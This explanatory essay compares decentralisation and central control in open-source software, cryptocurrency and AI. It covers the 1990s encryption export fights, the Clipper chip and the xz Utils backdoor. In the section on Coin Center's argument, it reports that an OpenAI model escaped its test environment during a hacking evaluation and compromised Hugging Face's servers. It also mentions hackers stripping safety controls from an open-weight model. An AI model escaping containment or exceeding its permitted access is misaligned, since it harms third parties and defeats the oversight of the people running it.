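# Decentralisation and central control in cryptocurrency, open-source software and AI

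## What decentralisation means in software, money and AI

Decentralisation means spreading power over a system among many parties, so that no single party can decide, stop or change what happens in it. Two movements made it a working principle in computing. Open-source programmers publish their code for anyone to copy and alter, and the designers of cryptocurrencies built money that runs without a bank. Both have since had to deal with bugs, thefts and disputes over the rules, which raise the question of whether some party should be able to stop a technology that can do harm and, if so, who should oversee that party. Developers of artificial intelligence now face a version of the same question.

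Central control and decentralisation both have drawbacks. *Decentralisation in the blockchain space* (Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman, 2021) points out that whoever controls a network's central server can watch, alter or cut off traffic, and can censor or tax the people who rely on the server. Removing the server also removes the means of intervening. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) notes that once a developer has published an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, the developer can no longer patch the copies or prevent harmful uses of them.

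People also use the word loosely. Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, found that computer science still has no agreed definition after more than half a century. One of their examples is federated learning, an AI method in which users' devices train a model on their own data and send updates to a server, which combines them. Researchers often call this decentralised because the data never leave the devices, although every device depends on that one server. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a system is decentralised without specifying which power is meant: running it, changing its rules, distributing it or paying for it.

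### Open-source projects

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that other programmers can read. Software is open source when its licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute that text. Copyright gives the author exclusive rights by default, so publishing code on a website does not by itself give others permission to change or redistribute it. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License that covers the core of Linux, require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. Permissive licences (MIT, BSD, Apache) require little more than credit, so a company can build the code into a product whose source code it keeps private.

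Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but a maintainer, who has the right to accept changes, decides whether it goes in. The company that runs the site where the code lives, often Microsoft's GitHub, controls one of the main ways the code is distributed. A foundation may hold the name and the money. At the Apache Software Foundation, Nobel and colleagues explain, the board manages funds and intellectual property and leaves technical decisions to each project's own committee. Employers have power too. In a 2020 survey that Nobel and colleagues cite, 48.7% of the contributors who responded had an employer paying them for the work, although contributors are usually pictured as volunteers. People who run the program control their own copy, and can decline an update and keep using the old version.

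A chokepoint is a part of the system that one party controls and everyone else needs, such as a trademark or the registry from which users download packages. When a dispute over a project can't be resolved any other way, the dissenters can fork it, which means copying the project and continuing it under different control.

### Blockchains

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep by following common rules for adding entries. Cryptocurrencies use such ledgers to record who owns which coins. Anyone may join Bitcoin or Ethereum, so the rules have to get strangers, some of them dishonest, to agree on one version of the ledger. *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms* (Halaburda, 2025) describes the two usual methods. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which operators called miners race to solve a computing puzzle. The winner adds the next batch of entries and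 earns a reward, provided later miners accept the batch as valid. Ethereum now uses proof of stake, in which operators called validators lock up coins as a deposit. A larger deposit gives a validator more chances to add entries, and a validator who proposes invalid ones can lose part of it.

Miners and validators decide which transactions enter the ledger. Core developers write the software, and everyone who runs it chooses whether to install a new version. A hard fork is a rule change that old software rejects, so the chain splits in two if some users refuse it. The design of these networks largely leaves it unclear who gets to settle such a change. Bodó and colleagues observed in 2021 that nobody had successfully written the procedure for changing the rules into the rules themselves, and they warned that networks without a visible structure tend to acquire an informal centre. Gazi, in *In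 Code We Trust* (2024), goes further and argues that the governance of the major blockchains is heavily centralised in practice.

Ethereum's ledger also holds programs, called smart contracts. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (Axelsen, Jensen and Ross, 2022) explains that a smart contract runs unconditionally and irreversibly for as long as the blockchain does, without needing the people who wrote it. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its funds and rules in smart contracts. The holders of its governance tokens, which are tradable and carry votes, usually decide what it does.

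### AI models

An AI model needs more parts than a program does, and different companies own them. Training code runs on specialised chips and processes a large body of data to produce the weights, billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. To run the model, an operator loads the weights into a second program and adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users often cannot see. Most operators also filter the model's inputs and outputs.

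Before training starts, suppliers hold much of the power. Nobel and colleagues list Nvidia and Google as the dominant designers of AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan as the manufacturer and the Dutch firm ASML as the source of essential manufacturing equipment. Electricity is also a constraint, and in some regions a new data centre can wait five to seven years for a grid connection. Owners of text and images can refuse to license them. The developer then decides what to train, how to train it and whether to release it.

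After release, control of an AI model depends on how it was released. Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service. The developer keeps the weights, so it can change the model overnight, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Licences may still set formal limits. Meta has required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence for its Llama models, and it prohibits certain uses. The Chinese company DeepSeek set looser terms for its R1 model, allowing commercial use, modification and even distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

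"Open weight" and "open source" differ in a way that matters for safety, though politicians often treat them as the same thing. A reviewer who suspects that a program leaks passwords can search its source code for the lines responsible and, if they find them, delete them and rebuild the program. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and train it further to change its behaviour, but nobody can read the numbers, as a programmer reads code, to see what the model will do. An outsider also can't rebuild the model from scratch without the training data and training code, which many developers of open-weight models keep to themselves. Nobel and colleagues cite a survey of 40 text generators described as "open" or "open source", in which roughly the bottom third came with weights and almost nothing else.

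### Three kinds of decentralisation

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed dividing decentralisation into three types. According to Axelsen and colleagues, architectural decentralisation concerns how many computers make up a system, and political decentralisation concerns how many people or organisations control those computers. Logical decentralisation concerns the system's interface and data. FreedomLab's *The emergence of the decentralized stack* contrasts an amorphous swarm, which is logically decentralised, with one large virtual computer.

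Bitcoin is decentralised in some respects but not others. Its machines are spread around the world, but its ledger is a single record, of which every participant should hold the same version. A few organisations control mining because, under Bitcoin's rules, a lone miner wins so rarely that miners join pools and share the rewards. Bodó and colleagues found that a handful of pools controlled most of the computing power in 2021, and Halaburda reported much the same in 2025, naming AntPool and ViaBTC among the dominant ones. Proof of stake has not solved the problem. Lido, a service that stakes coins for their owners, accounted for over 30% of all staked ether for more than a year, though its share later fell below that. Bitcoin miners own their machines and can switch pools, so a pool has less control over those machines than a company has over its own servers. But while the miners stay, a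 few large pools could together delay or block transactions they dislike.

Yahya (2018), writing for a16z, a venture capital firm with investments in cryptocurrency, argued in *The Four Horsemen of Centralization* that "decentralisation" should be used only in its political sense. Engineers already had "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for the architectural sense, and "unified" for a ledger with one state. That seems right wherever the issue is who can stop something. A closed AI model may run in dozens of data centres, but one company can withdraw it from all of them. Yahya divides power into admitting people to a network, enforcing its rules, changing them and profiting from them. Changing the rules is in many ways the most important, because whoever can do it can easily acquire the other powers. Counting the parties that hold power captures only part of this. Szeląg and colleagues object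 that the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of parties who together hold more than half of the power in a system, leaves out how those parties depend on one another.

A system can score well on every measure of decentralisation and still be unsafe. *SoK* (2022), a survey of decentralisation in blockchains, notes that a centralised system can be more or less secure than a decentralised one, depending on the threat.

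### Exit, voice and the right to fork

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people under another party's power can respond in two ways. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. An unhappy employee, for example, can resign or complain to the boss. Hirschman thought that protest becomes less likely as leaving becomes easier. In one of his examples, rulers in Latin America encouraged their critics to go into exile.

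Forking an open-source project is an unusually comfortable form of exit, because the licence lets programmers take all of the code with them. They leave behind the project's name, most of its users and any chokepoint that the old maintainers control. Easy exit may strengthen voice here, since maintainers who know that contributors can leave with the code have a reason to listen to them. *Exit and voice in free/open source software*, an essay on a personal website, counts forking as a third option alongside exit and voice, because a user who wants a change can pay another programmer to make it. That works for small private changes, but someone who disagrees with a project's whole direction has to redo the changes at every new release and eventually ends up running a separate project.

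People who leave a blockchain by forking it copy the ledger, including everyone's balance, as well as the code, but they cannot copy the currency's market price. Because money is worth more when more people accept it, *Cryptocurrency Forking as Voice and Exit* predicts that one version of a forked currency will prevail in the long run and the others will disappear.

Customers of a closed AI model have only a weak form of exit, since they can move to a competitor but take nothing with them. Voice may not help them much more. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) observes that online communities give users plenty of room for self-expression but generally no direct control over policy, and subscribers to an AI service are in much the same position. People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep running them whatever the developer later decides, but they need chips to do so. A group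 that forks a large model may therefore only exchange dependence on the developer for dependence on a cloud company.

Exit has another limit, which is probably the more serious one for AI. It protects users from whoever is in charge, but it doesn't protect other people whom a user harms. Criminals can fork as freely as anyone else, and some built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails, on the open model GPT-J.

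### The mailing lists of the 1990s

Some designers of early digital money and some of the first people to write about the risks of AI met in the same places online. The cypherpunks wanted to use strong encryption to change who holds power in society. John Gilmore co-founded their mailing list in the early 1990s. When the list lost its original home, Rodger (2001) recalled in *R.I.P. Cypherpunks* that it had mixed revolutionary politics with advanced mathematics. The Extropians, who had their own list, were optimistic about technology and looked forward to much longer lives, nanotechnology and far more powerful computers.

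The Cypherpunks and Extropians mailing lists shared enough readers to cause confusion. In a September 1993 Cypherpunks thread titled *a horrible conspiracy revealed!*, Richard Kennaway wrote that he had nearly filtered out the discussion before noticing which list it was on. Timothy May replied that the Extropians' list software apparently originated in work by Perry Metzger, whom he called "our own Perry".

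Hal Finney took part in both. In *Bitcoin and Me*, he describes working on an early version of the encryption program PGP and running an anonymous remailer, a service that forwards email without revealing the sender. The economist Robin Hanson, on the blog Overcoming Bias, remembers him as one of the sharpest contributors to the Extropians list in the early 1990s. In 2008 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto announced Bitcoin on a cryptography mailing list. Most of the list's readers were sceptical, but Finney, who had been among them for many years, was more positive.

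According to CryptoCoinsNews, Nick Szabo, an early theorist of smart contracts, also joined the Extropians' discussions of cryptography. So did Wei Dai, who moved furthest into AI. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists Dai's posts to the Cypherpunks from 1994 to 1996, to the Extropians from 1997 to 2003, and then to SL4 and LessWrong, two forums where AI was a major subject. Dai's home page lists both b-money, a scheme for untraceable pseudonymous users to pay one another and enforce contracts without outside help, and a series of posts on decision theory and AI safety.

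Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who later founded LessWrong, started SL4 as an offshoot of the Extropians list. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant in both remembers the founder as "Eli-something-or-other" and the big topic as artificial general intelligence. Prisco, in *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, traces Bitcoin back to the Extropians with evident affection, but has reservations about DAOs because he thinks people rather than software should make the important decisions.

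## Export controls and key escrow for encryption in the 1990s

PGP, the program that Hal Finney helped to write, brought programmers into conflict with American arms law. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but they needed a licence from the State Department to send it abroad. This was because the government classed it as a munition, under the same laws as rocket launchers, as the cryptographer Matt Blaze recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Even a free program needed a licence before its author could post it on the internet. The government was unlikely to license encryption it couldn't break, and this discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products at all.

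### PGP on the internet and on paper

Phil Zimmermann, an American software engineer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email, in June 1991. He hurried the release because of a Senate bill, according to *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, his sworn statement for a later lawsuit. The bill contained a non-binding resolution that makers of secure communications equipment should give the government a way to read encrypted messages. The resolution soon failed, but Zimmermann feared a binding version and wanted as many people as possible to have the program before one passed.

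Copies of PGP quickly left the country. The US Customs Service spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had broken the export law, and its officers questioned him without a lawyer when he landed near Washington in November 1994. They closed the case in January 1996 without an indictment, so no court decided whether a programmer who gives software away at home is responsible when it crosses a border. Prosecutors of cryptocurrency developers raised a related question decades later. PGP's credits omitted Finney's work in these years. In a note added later to the *Author's preface to the book* (1995), Zimmermann explained that it had not been safe to name a contributor who lived within easy reach of US prosecutors.

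MIT Press published the source code of PGP as a $55 book in March 1995. It used a typeface that scanners could read, so a buyer abroad could scan the pages and compile the code into a working program. Zimmermann reasoned that the government would find it politically hard to ban the export of a book found in public libraries. MIT Press asked the State Department to confirm that the book needed no licence, got no answer and published anyway.

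The department had already cleared another book containing encryption code. But when a Mr Karn asked to export a floppy disk with essentially the same code as a published book, officials classed the disk as a defence article. Later rules kept the distinction between paper and disk, although the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. The distinction probably protected little, since any foreign government or criminal group could afford to have printed code scanned or typed in.

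### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The government worried that criminals would buy it, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T recalled its first version and agreed to use the NSA's chip, called Clipper. The government promised to buy a significant number of the new devices. The Clinton administration announced the scheme in April 1993. Companies that used the chip could export their products freely.

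Clipper relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the keys and releases them to the police when the law allows. A call between two Clipper phones would go as follows:

1. The phones agree on a session key, an 80-bit number that they use for that call only.
2. The caller's chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its own unit key, which the manufacturer assigned to that chip alone.
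3. The chip adds its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the session key and other data. It encrypts all 128 bits with a "family key" that every Clipper chip shares, and sends the result, the Law Enforcement Access Field, along with the call.
4. The other chip checks the field and refuses to decrypt the call if the check fails.
5. Police with a wiretap record the call and the field, open the field with the family key and read the serial number.
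6. Two federal agencies each hold half of every unit key. They give the police the two halves for that serial number, which together unlock the session key, and the session key unlocks the call.

Neither agency could listen in alone, and an ordinary eavesdropper still faced a strong cipher. Critics asked why a criminal would choose a phone that the government had announced it could tap, and how anyone would keep a database of everybody's keys safe. They also distrusted the cipher because the NSA had designed it and kept it secret. The government's answer to the first point was weak, because the standard issued by NIST, the federal standards agency, did not oblige anyone to use Clipper and criminals could buy something else.

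### Blaze's forgery

Blaze found that people could also use the chip itself without giving the police access, because the check in step 4 was weak. The receiving chip doesn't have the caller's unit key, so it can't decrypt the session key to see whether it is the right one. It can test only the 16-bit checksum, which has 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible values, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

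Blaze (1994) turned this into an attack in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. The sender's chip has the same test, so the sender feeds it random strings until one passes, then transmits that string in place of the genuine field. The receiving chip accepts the string, and the two parties communicate using the NSA's cipher at full strength. Police who decrypt the field find a random serial number and a random key.

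Blaze worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and the NSA had given him prototype cards to experiment with. Each attempt took 38 milliseconds on one card, so the search took 65,536 × 0.038 seconds on average, or about 42 minutes. That is far too long to wait for a phone call to connect, but tolerable for email or a stored file, and 60 cards could finish in under 45 seconds. With a 32-bit checksum, the same search on one card would have taken about five years. But the 128-bit field had no room for the extra bits. The designers would have had to take bits from its other parts or enlarge it, which meant re-engineering much of the system. In some uses, two people who both wanted to evade the police could do so even more easily. The sender could leave the field out, and the receiver's chip could generate one and feed it back to itself.

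The New York Times reported the attack on its front page. On 2 June 1994 Blaze's colleague Steve Bellovin sent the details to the Cypherpunks list in *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (smb, 1994), and the government replied the same day. In its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, NIST stressed that the attack did not expose anybody's messages and was too slow for telephone calls. Blaze had made both points himself. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably just use a device without escrow. This was a fair reply to Blaze, but in making it NIST conceded the critics' main objection to Clipper.

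The flaw was probably not why Clipper failed. Blaze thought in 2011 that the scheme would have failed even with a perfect checksum, because software could by then encrypt at almost no cost, while Clipper required buyers to pay for a special chip. AT&T was the only company that built a full product around the chip.

### The studies of 1996 and 1997

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) was written by a 16-member committee that took the government's worries seriously. Thirteen members were cleared to see secret material, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without seeing it. The committee expected encryption to spread whatever the government did. It judged that the benefits of encryption outweighed the drawbacks, partly because encryption prevents crime as well as hiding it, for example by protecting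 companies from espionage and power grids from intruders.

The committee recommended relaxing the export controls in stages rather than abolishing them, partly to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt. It advised making products with 56-bit keys easy to export, as certain products with 40-bit keys already were. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying every key would have 65,536 times as many to try with 56 bits as with 40. The committee also advised the government to test escrow on its own communications and stop promoting it aggressively to everyone else, since nobody had run such a system on a large scale or shown that it would solve the main problems of the police. It proposed more research into new methods of investigation, which it expected to help the police more than pushing escrow on unwilling buyers.

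By then the government had moved from Clipper to broader plans for "key recovery", in which private companies could hold the keys. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) examined what any such plan would require, regardless of who held the keys or how they were divided. The 11 authors included Blaze and John Gilmore, the Cypherpunks' co-founder. The police wanted keys within two hours, at any hour of the day, for calls as well as files, and without the user finding out. The key holders would therefore have to guard a very valuable collection of secrets for years while keeping it ready for quick use. The authors concluded that a secure system on that scale was far beyond their field's experience and might cost many billions of dollars.

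They also rejected the claim that businesses needed key recovery for their own purposes. A company may want a spare key to its stored files, but if it loses the key to a phone call, it can call again. A spare copy of a key used for signing contracts does harm, because the signer can then claim that somebody else signed. In the 1998 edition, quoted in Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*, they put the burden of proof on those who wanted key recovery. They deliberately left the political questions aside, which makes the paper more persuasive, because even a reader who fully trusted the government would have to answer its engineering objections.

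### Source code as speech

Other opponents went to court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, whose input nobody can work out from their output. Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to make a point about these rules, by showing how to turn a hash function into an encryption program. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the code, his instructions in English and his academic paper, though it later exempted the paper. He sued in February 1995.

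In December 1996, President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce still required a licence for putting encryption code online, and Bernstein added the department to his suit.

Bernstein won in the district court and then, by two votes to one, in the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) reasoned that cryptographers write source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians write equations. US courts apply the First Amendment, which protects free speech, especially strictly to rules that require permission before publication. The export rules set no real limit on officials' discretion. Officials had to decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not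 appeal to a court.

Judge Nelson disagreed. He compared encryption code to the parts of a lockbox and argued that most people who export it want it to work and have no interest in reading it. Fletcher replied that a scientific text does not lose its protection just because it is also useful.

Fletcher called the ruling narrow. She did not hold that all software is speech, and she expressed no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a compiler produces from source code for a computer to run. She also noted that the government might be able to block a publication that would do direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation, but the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would do such damage.

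Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government then loosened the rules for open-source encryption before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too heavy. He lost in 2003 because a government lawyer had promised not to enforce several parts of them against researchers like him, so he could no longer show that they threatened him. The judge never decided whether the rules then in force were constitutional, as Bernstein complained in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003),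 a post on a law professor's blog, attributes the outcome to the government's habit of easing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. People still cite the case for the principle that code is speech, although the withdrawn opinion is not binding on any court.

A second case left a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held for another appeals court that the First Amendment protects source code, even though code also performs a function. Courts should consider that function when weighing the government's reasons for a restriction. The government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it, though Martin accepted that national security can outweigh the right to publish. He sent the case back for the lower court to consider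 the new export rules, and the decision left open how much protection source code has.

The new rules, issued in January 2000, ended most of the dispute in practice. Companies no longer needed a special licence to export mass-market products with strong encryption, a looser rule than the National Research Council had recommended.

### What the police and intelligence agencies lost

The government worried that encryption would hinder both foreign intelligence gathering and policing. A State Department official told the court in Bernstein's case that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide information vital to national security, and named terrorists and drug smugglers among those who could use it. Police feared that wiretaps would stop working. The National Research Council agreed that some investigations and prosecutions would suffer badly if the police could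 not read criminals' messages.

An annual federal report on wiretaps provided evidence on the second worry. Since 2002 it has counted the cases where encryption kept investigators from the evidence they wanted. Blaze found that in 2010, a decade after the relaxation, investigators met encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps, and it didn't stop them in any of the six. He explained that with enough effort, police can usually get a readable copy of a message from the phone or computer that sent it or from a company that stores it. Encryption makes mass surveillance hard but gives a particular suspect much less protection.

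These figures show that the worst predictions about wiretaps had not come true by 2010. They don't count the wiretaps that police never requested because they expected encryption to make them useless, and they predate the messaging apps that now encrypt by default. They also exclude foreign intelligence, where any losses would be secret, so the agencies' main claim has never been tested publicly.

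Encryption helped some criminals. eWeek quotes Zimmermann as wishing that criminals and terrorists did not use PGP, "but they do". He defended the decision to allow it, saying it had also saved lives. Amnesty International used PGP, and human rights workers used it to protect witnesses in Burma, Guatemala and the Balkans.

### Coin Center's comparison with open-weight AI

In July 2026 Coin Center, an American group that lobbies for cryptocurrency, argued in *America Should Out-Open China* that limits on open-weight AI would repeat the mistake of the Clipper chip. It said that criminals and hostile states would never have used encryption that the government could read. Strong encryption was already available around the world, so a weakened version would have handicapped only people who obeyed the rules. Coin Center thinks the same is true of AI, since attackers can download capable Chinese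 models whatever American law requires.

Its best example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from its test environment and compromised Hugging Face's servers. The company's investigators first tried commercial closed models, but the models' safety rules stopped them from processing the attack commands and malicious code. The investigators finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran on their own machines, so they didn't have to send stolen passwords to an outside firm.

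*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, adds evidence that restricted capabilities spread anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own, to a small group of organisations. Within weeks the security firms Vidoc and Aisle had got comparable results on the same programs by combining older open-weight models. They knew beforehand that those programs contained serious flaws, which makes the result less impressive, but it still suggests that holding back one model delays the spread of its capabilities only briefly.

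The comparison is imperfect because encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a criminal's plans, but it doesn't carry out the crime. An AI model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software and writes the program to exploit it does much of the work of the attack, and the hospital never agreed to take that risk. Neither did Hugging Face, which a closed OpenAI model attacked. Keeping weights secret therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but OpenAI could at least change or withdraw that model. Nobody can change or withdraw every copy of GLM 5.2, and the R Street Institute reports that within weeks of its release, hackers on Russian-language sites were discussing how to strip out its safety controls.

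Coin Center accepts that open models will help criminals and wants the law to punish bad conduct instead of controlling everyone's tools. That approach worked tolerably well for encryption because the police had other ways to get a suspect's messages. Punishment works less well against an attack from abroad that has already shut down a hospital. The difference in who gets hurt makes a mistake about open models more harmful, but it does not make restrictions easier to enforce, and the Clipper episode is still evidence that they are hard to enforce. Clipper's designers tried to control a device held by people who had no reason to cooperate, and a developer who publishes model weights with built-in safeguards is attempting the same thing.

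Leading AI models are easier to control before release than PGP was. One engineer wrote the first version of PGP without funding, but training a leading AI model takes a great deal of money and specialised chips, so far fewer parties can do it and a government can find them more easily.

The court rulings also give open-weight developers less help than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. In Bernstein, Judge Fletcher protected source code because people write it for other people to read, and she did not rule on object code. Weights are closer to object code, since a computer can use them but nobody can read them as an explanation of an idea. A developer could still argue that publishing weights is scientific communication, but the courts did not decide that question in Bernstein or Junger.

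## The xz Utils backdoor and the security of open code

Open-source programmers claim that code is safer when outsiders can look for mistakes in it, a general version of the complaint about Clipper's secret cipher. The programmer Eric Raymond gave the claim its best-known form in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

Raymond called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Torvalds wanted as many people as possible to debug Linux, even if that made it less stable. In Raymond's fuller version, a large enough group of testers and co-developers will identify almost every problem quickly, and the fix will be obvious to one of them. He contrasted this "bazaar" with the "cathedral" of most commercial software, where a few dedicated people examine a program for months before trusting it.

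Raymond's argument fits bugs that users run into. A program crashes, a user complains, and somebody who knows that part of the code recognises the cause. A security flaw may trouble nobody until an attacker uses it, so someone has to look for it. That work is slow and needs training, and volunteers, who choose their own tasks, may never choose to do it. The argument also covers only accidental bugs, not those a contributor writes on purpose and hides.

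### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a free program for compressing files, and Linux systems use it widely. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some helpers between 2005 and 2008, and in 2021 he was still maintaining the program without pay. On 29 October that year someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch to the project's mailing list. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what followed from public emails and code records.

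Jia Tan sent more harmless patches, and Collin accepted several. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long to be accepted, and in May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow. In June he explained that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and pointed out that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it, but the community wanted more and Collin should consider handing part of the work to someone else. The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses in this campaign appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. Whoever was behind Jia Tan probably invented these people to put pressure on Collin.

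The pressure worked, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023 they published their first release and arranged for a Google service that tests open-source programs to send them its bug reports about xz. They added the backdoor in February 2024, more than two years after their first patch.

Open-source projects often publish their code in two forms. The repository records every change, with its author and date. The release archive is a packaged copy from which Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora build their own versions. Jia Tan put most of the malicious code in the repository, disguised as sample files for testing the program, which nobody could read as source code. The part that activated it was only in the release archive, so a reviewer who read only the repository would have missed it. Archives routinely contain a few files that the repository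 lacks, so one more did not look suspicious.

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. OpenSSH doesn't use xz itself, but Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu had modified it so that it also loaded part of xz. The attacker could have run commands on those systems without logging in. Jia Tan and several apparently fake users lobbied the distributions to adopt the new release.

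Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a Debian test system were using too much processing power. A failed login that should have taken 0.3 seconds was taking 0.8. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the delay to the xz project's releases. He reported the backdoor on a public mailing list on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first bad release. In the post, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he added that he was not a security researcher.

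### How openness affected the attack and the response

Open development made the attack easier to start. Jia Tan could join the project without a job interview or an identity check, read on a public mailing list how overstretched Collin was, and study how the distributions built their software.

Freund caught the backdoor because a program ran slowly, not because anyone had spotted it by reading the code. A user of closed software could also have noticed the delay, but would have had to report it to the vendor and wait for an answer. Freund could trace the delay to xz, compare the release archive with the repository and show everybody the difference. He was probably just in time, because users of Red Hat's distributions had already seen errors from a testing tool, and Jia Tan had responded with a new release that removed the errors and kept the backdoor.

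After Freund found the backdoor, openness helped a great deal. He warned the distributions privately on 28 March, and Debian withdrew the release the same day. Another programmer wrote a script to check whether a machine was vulnerable, and a third extracted the malicious code so that others could study it. The bad versions had reached mostly pre-release systems. GitHub, a chokepoint for the project, disabled the xz repository, which broke the links to the evidence in Freund's message. Alexander Patrakov posted new links to a copy on another site the next day.

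The Intercept (2024) credited Freund with averting a large-scale catastrophe. His discovery offers little reassurance, because one lucky catch does not reveal how many similar backdoors remain undetected. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* argued that the particular programs involved hardly mattered, since an attacker who found this route closed would have picked another.

### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

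Heartbleed was an accidental flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts web connections, and was present in released code from March 2012 to April 2014. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was long and ask for it back. The server would then return up to 64 kilobytes of other data from its memory, sometimes including secret keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) estimated that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. The consultancy Codenomicon and Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw independently within two weeks of each other, and the OpenSSL team published a fix on 7 April. All but five of the top 100 sites were safe within a day. Across the top million, the share of encrypted sites still vulnerable fell from 11.5% after two days to 3.1% in early June, with most of that progress in the first two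 weeks. Durumeric and colleagues then warned the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, in two waves so that they could measure the effect, and found that a warning raised the rate of patching by 47%.

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep records of their own activity. An outside contributor proposed the feature that caused it in July 2013, and the volunteers who ran the project reviewed and accepted it. Nobody reported the danger to them for eight years, although thousands of other packages came to include Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to study major incidents, found in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that the flaw affected virtually every organisation with a network. An engineer at Alibaba reported it on 24 November 2021. The volunteers prepared the fix in public, and on 9 December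 a Chinese security company posted about the flaw, possibly after studying the draft. The volunteers released the finished fix the next day and had to repair several related flaws before the end of the month. Within five days of the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. The board found less successful exploitation than many experts had predicted, but patching was slow and expensive. One US government department spent 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw in its own networks, and the board expected vulnerable copies to remain for a decade or longer.

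Raymond's law describes fairly well what happened after both flaws were reported, as the developers understood and fixed each one in days. But the flaws took years to find, and the people who found them worked for Google, Codenomicon and Alibaba, which had security staff. The Log4j volunteers had written their component without pay and then had to repair it in an emergency for companies that used it for free.

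### Open and closed software compared

Famous failures of open code do not show that closed code is safer. Guido Schryen, in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011), compared the published flaws of 17 widely used packages, including rival pairs such as Firefox and Internet Explorer. He found no significant difference between open and closed packages in how flaws came to light or how developers patched them. The particular developer's policy seemed to matter more.

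Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other developers' software, measures repair time more directly because it gives every developer the same 90-day deadline. Its *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) covers flaws the team reported from 2019 to 2021. Linux developers took 25 days on average to fix theirs, compared with 44 for Google, 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. The Linux average is based on only 25 flaws, and Linux has far more paid developers than xz did, so the result is weak evidence about how quickly small projects fix flaws.

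Both comparisons count only flaws that somebody found and recorded, and a developer of closed software can repair a flaw without telling anyone. A program with few published flaws may be well made, or nobody may have looked for them.

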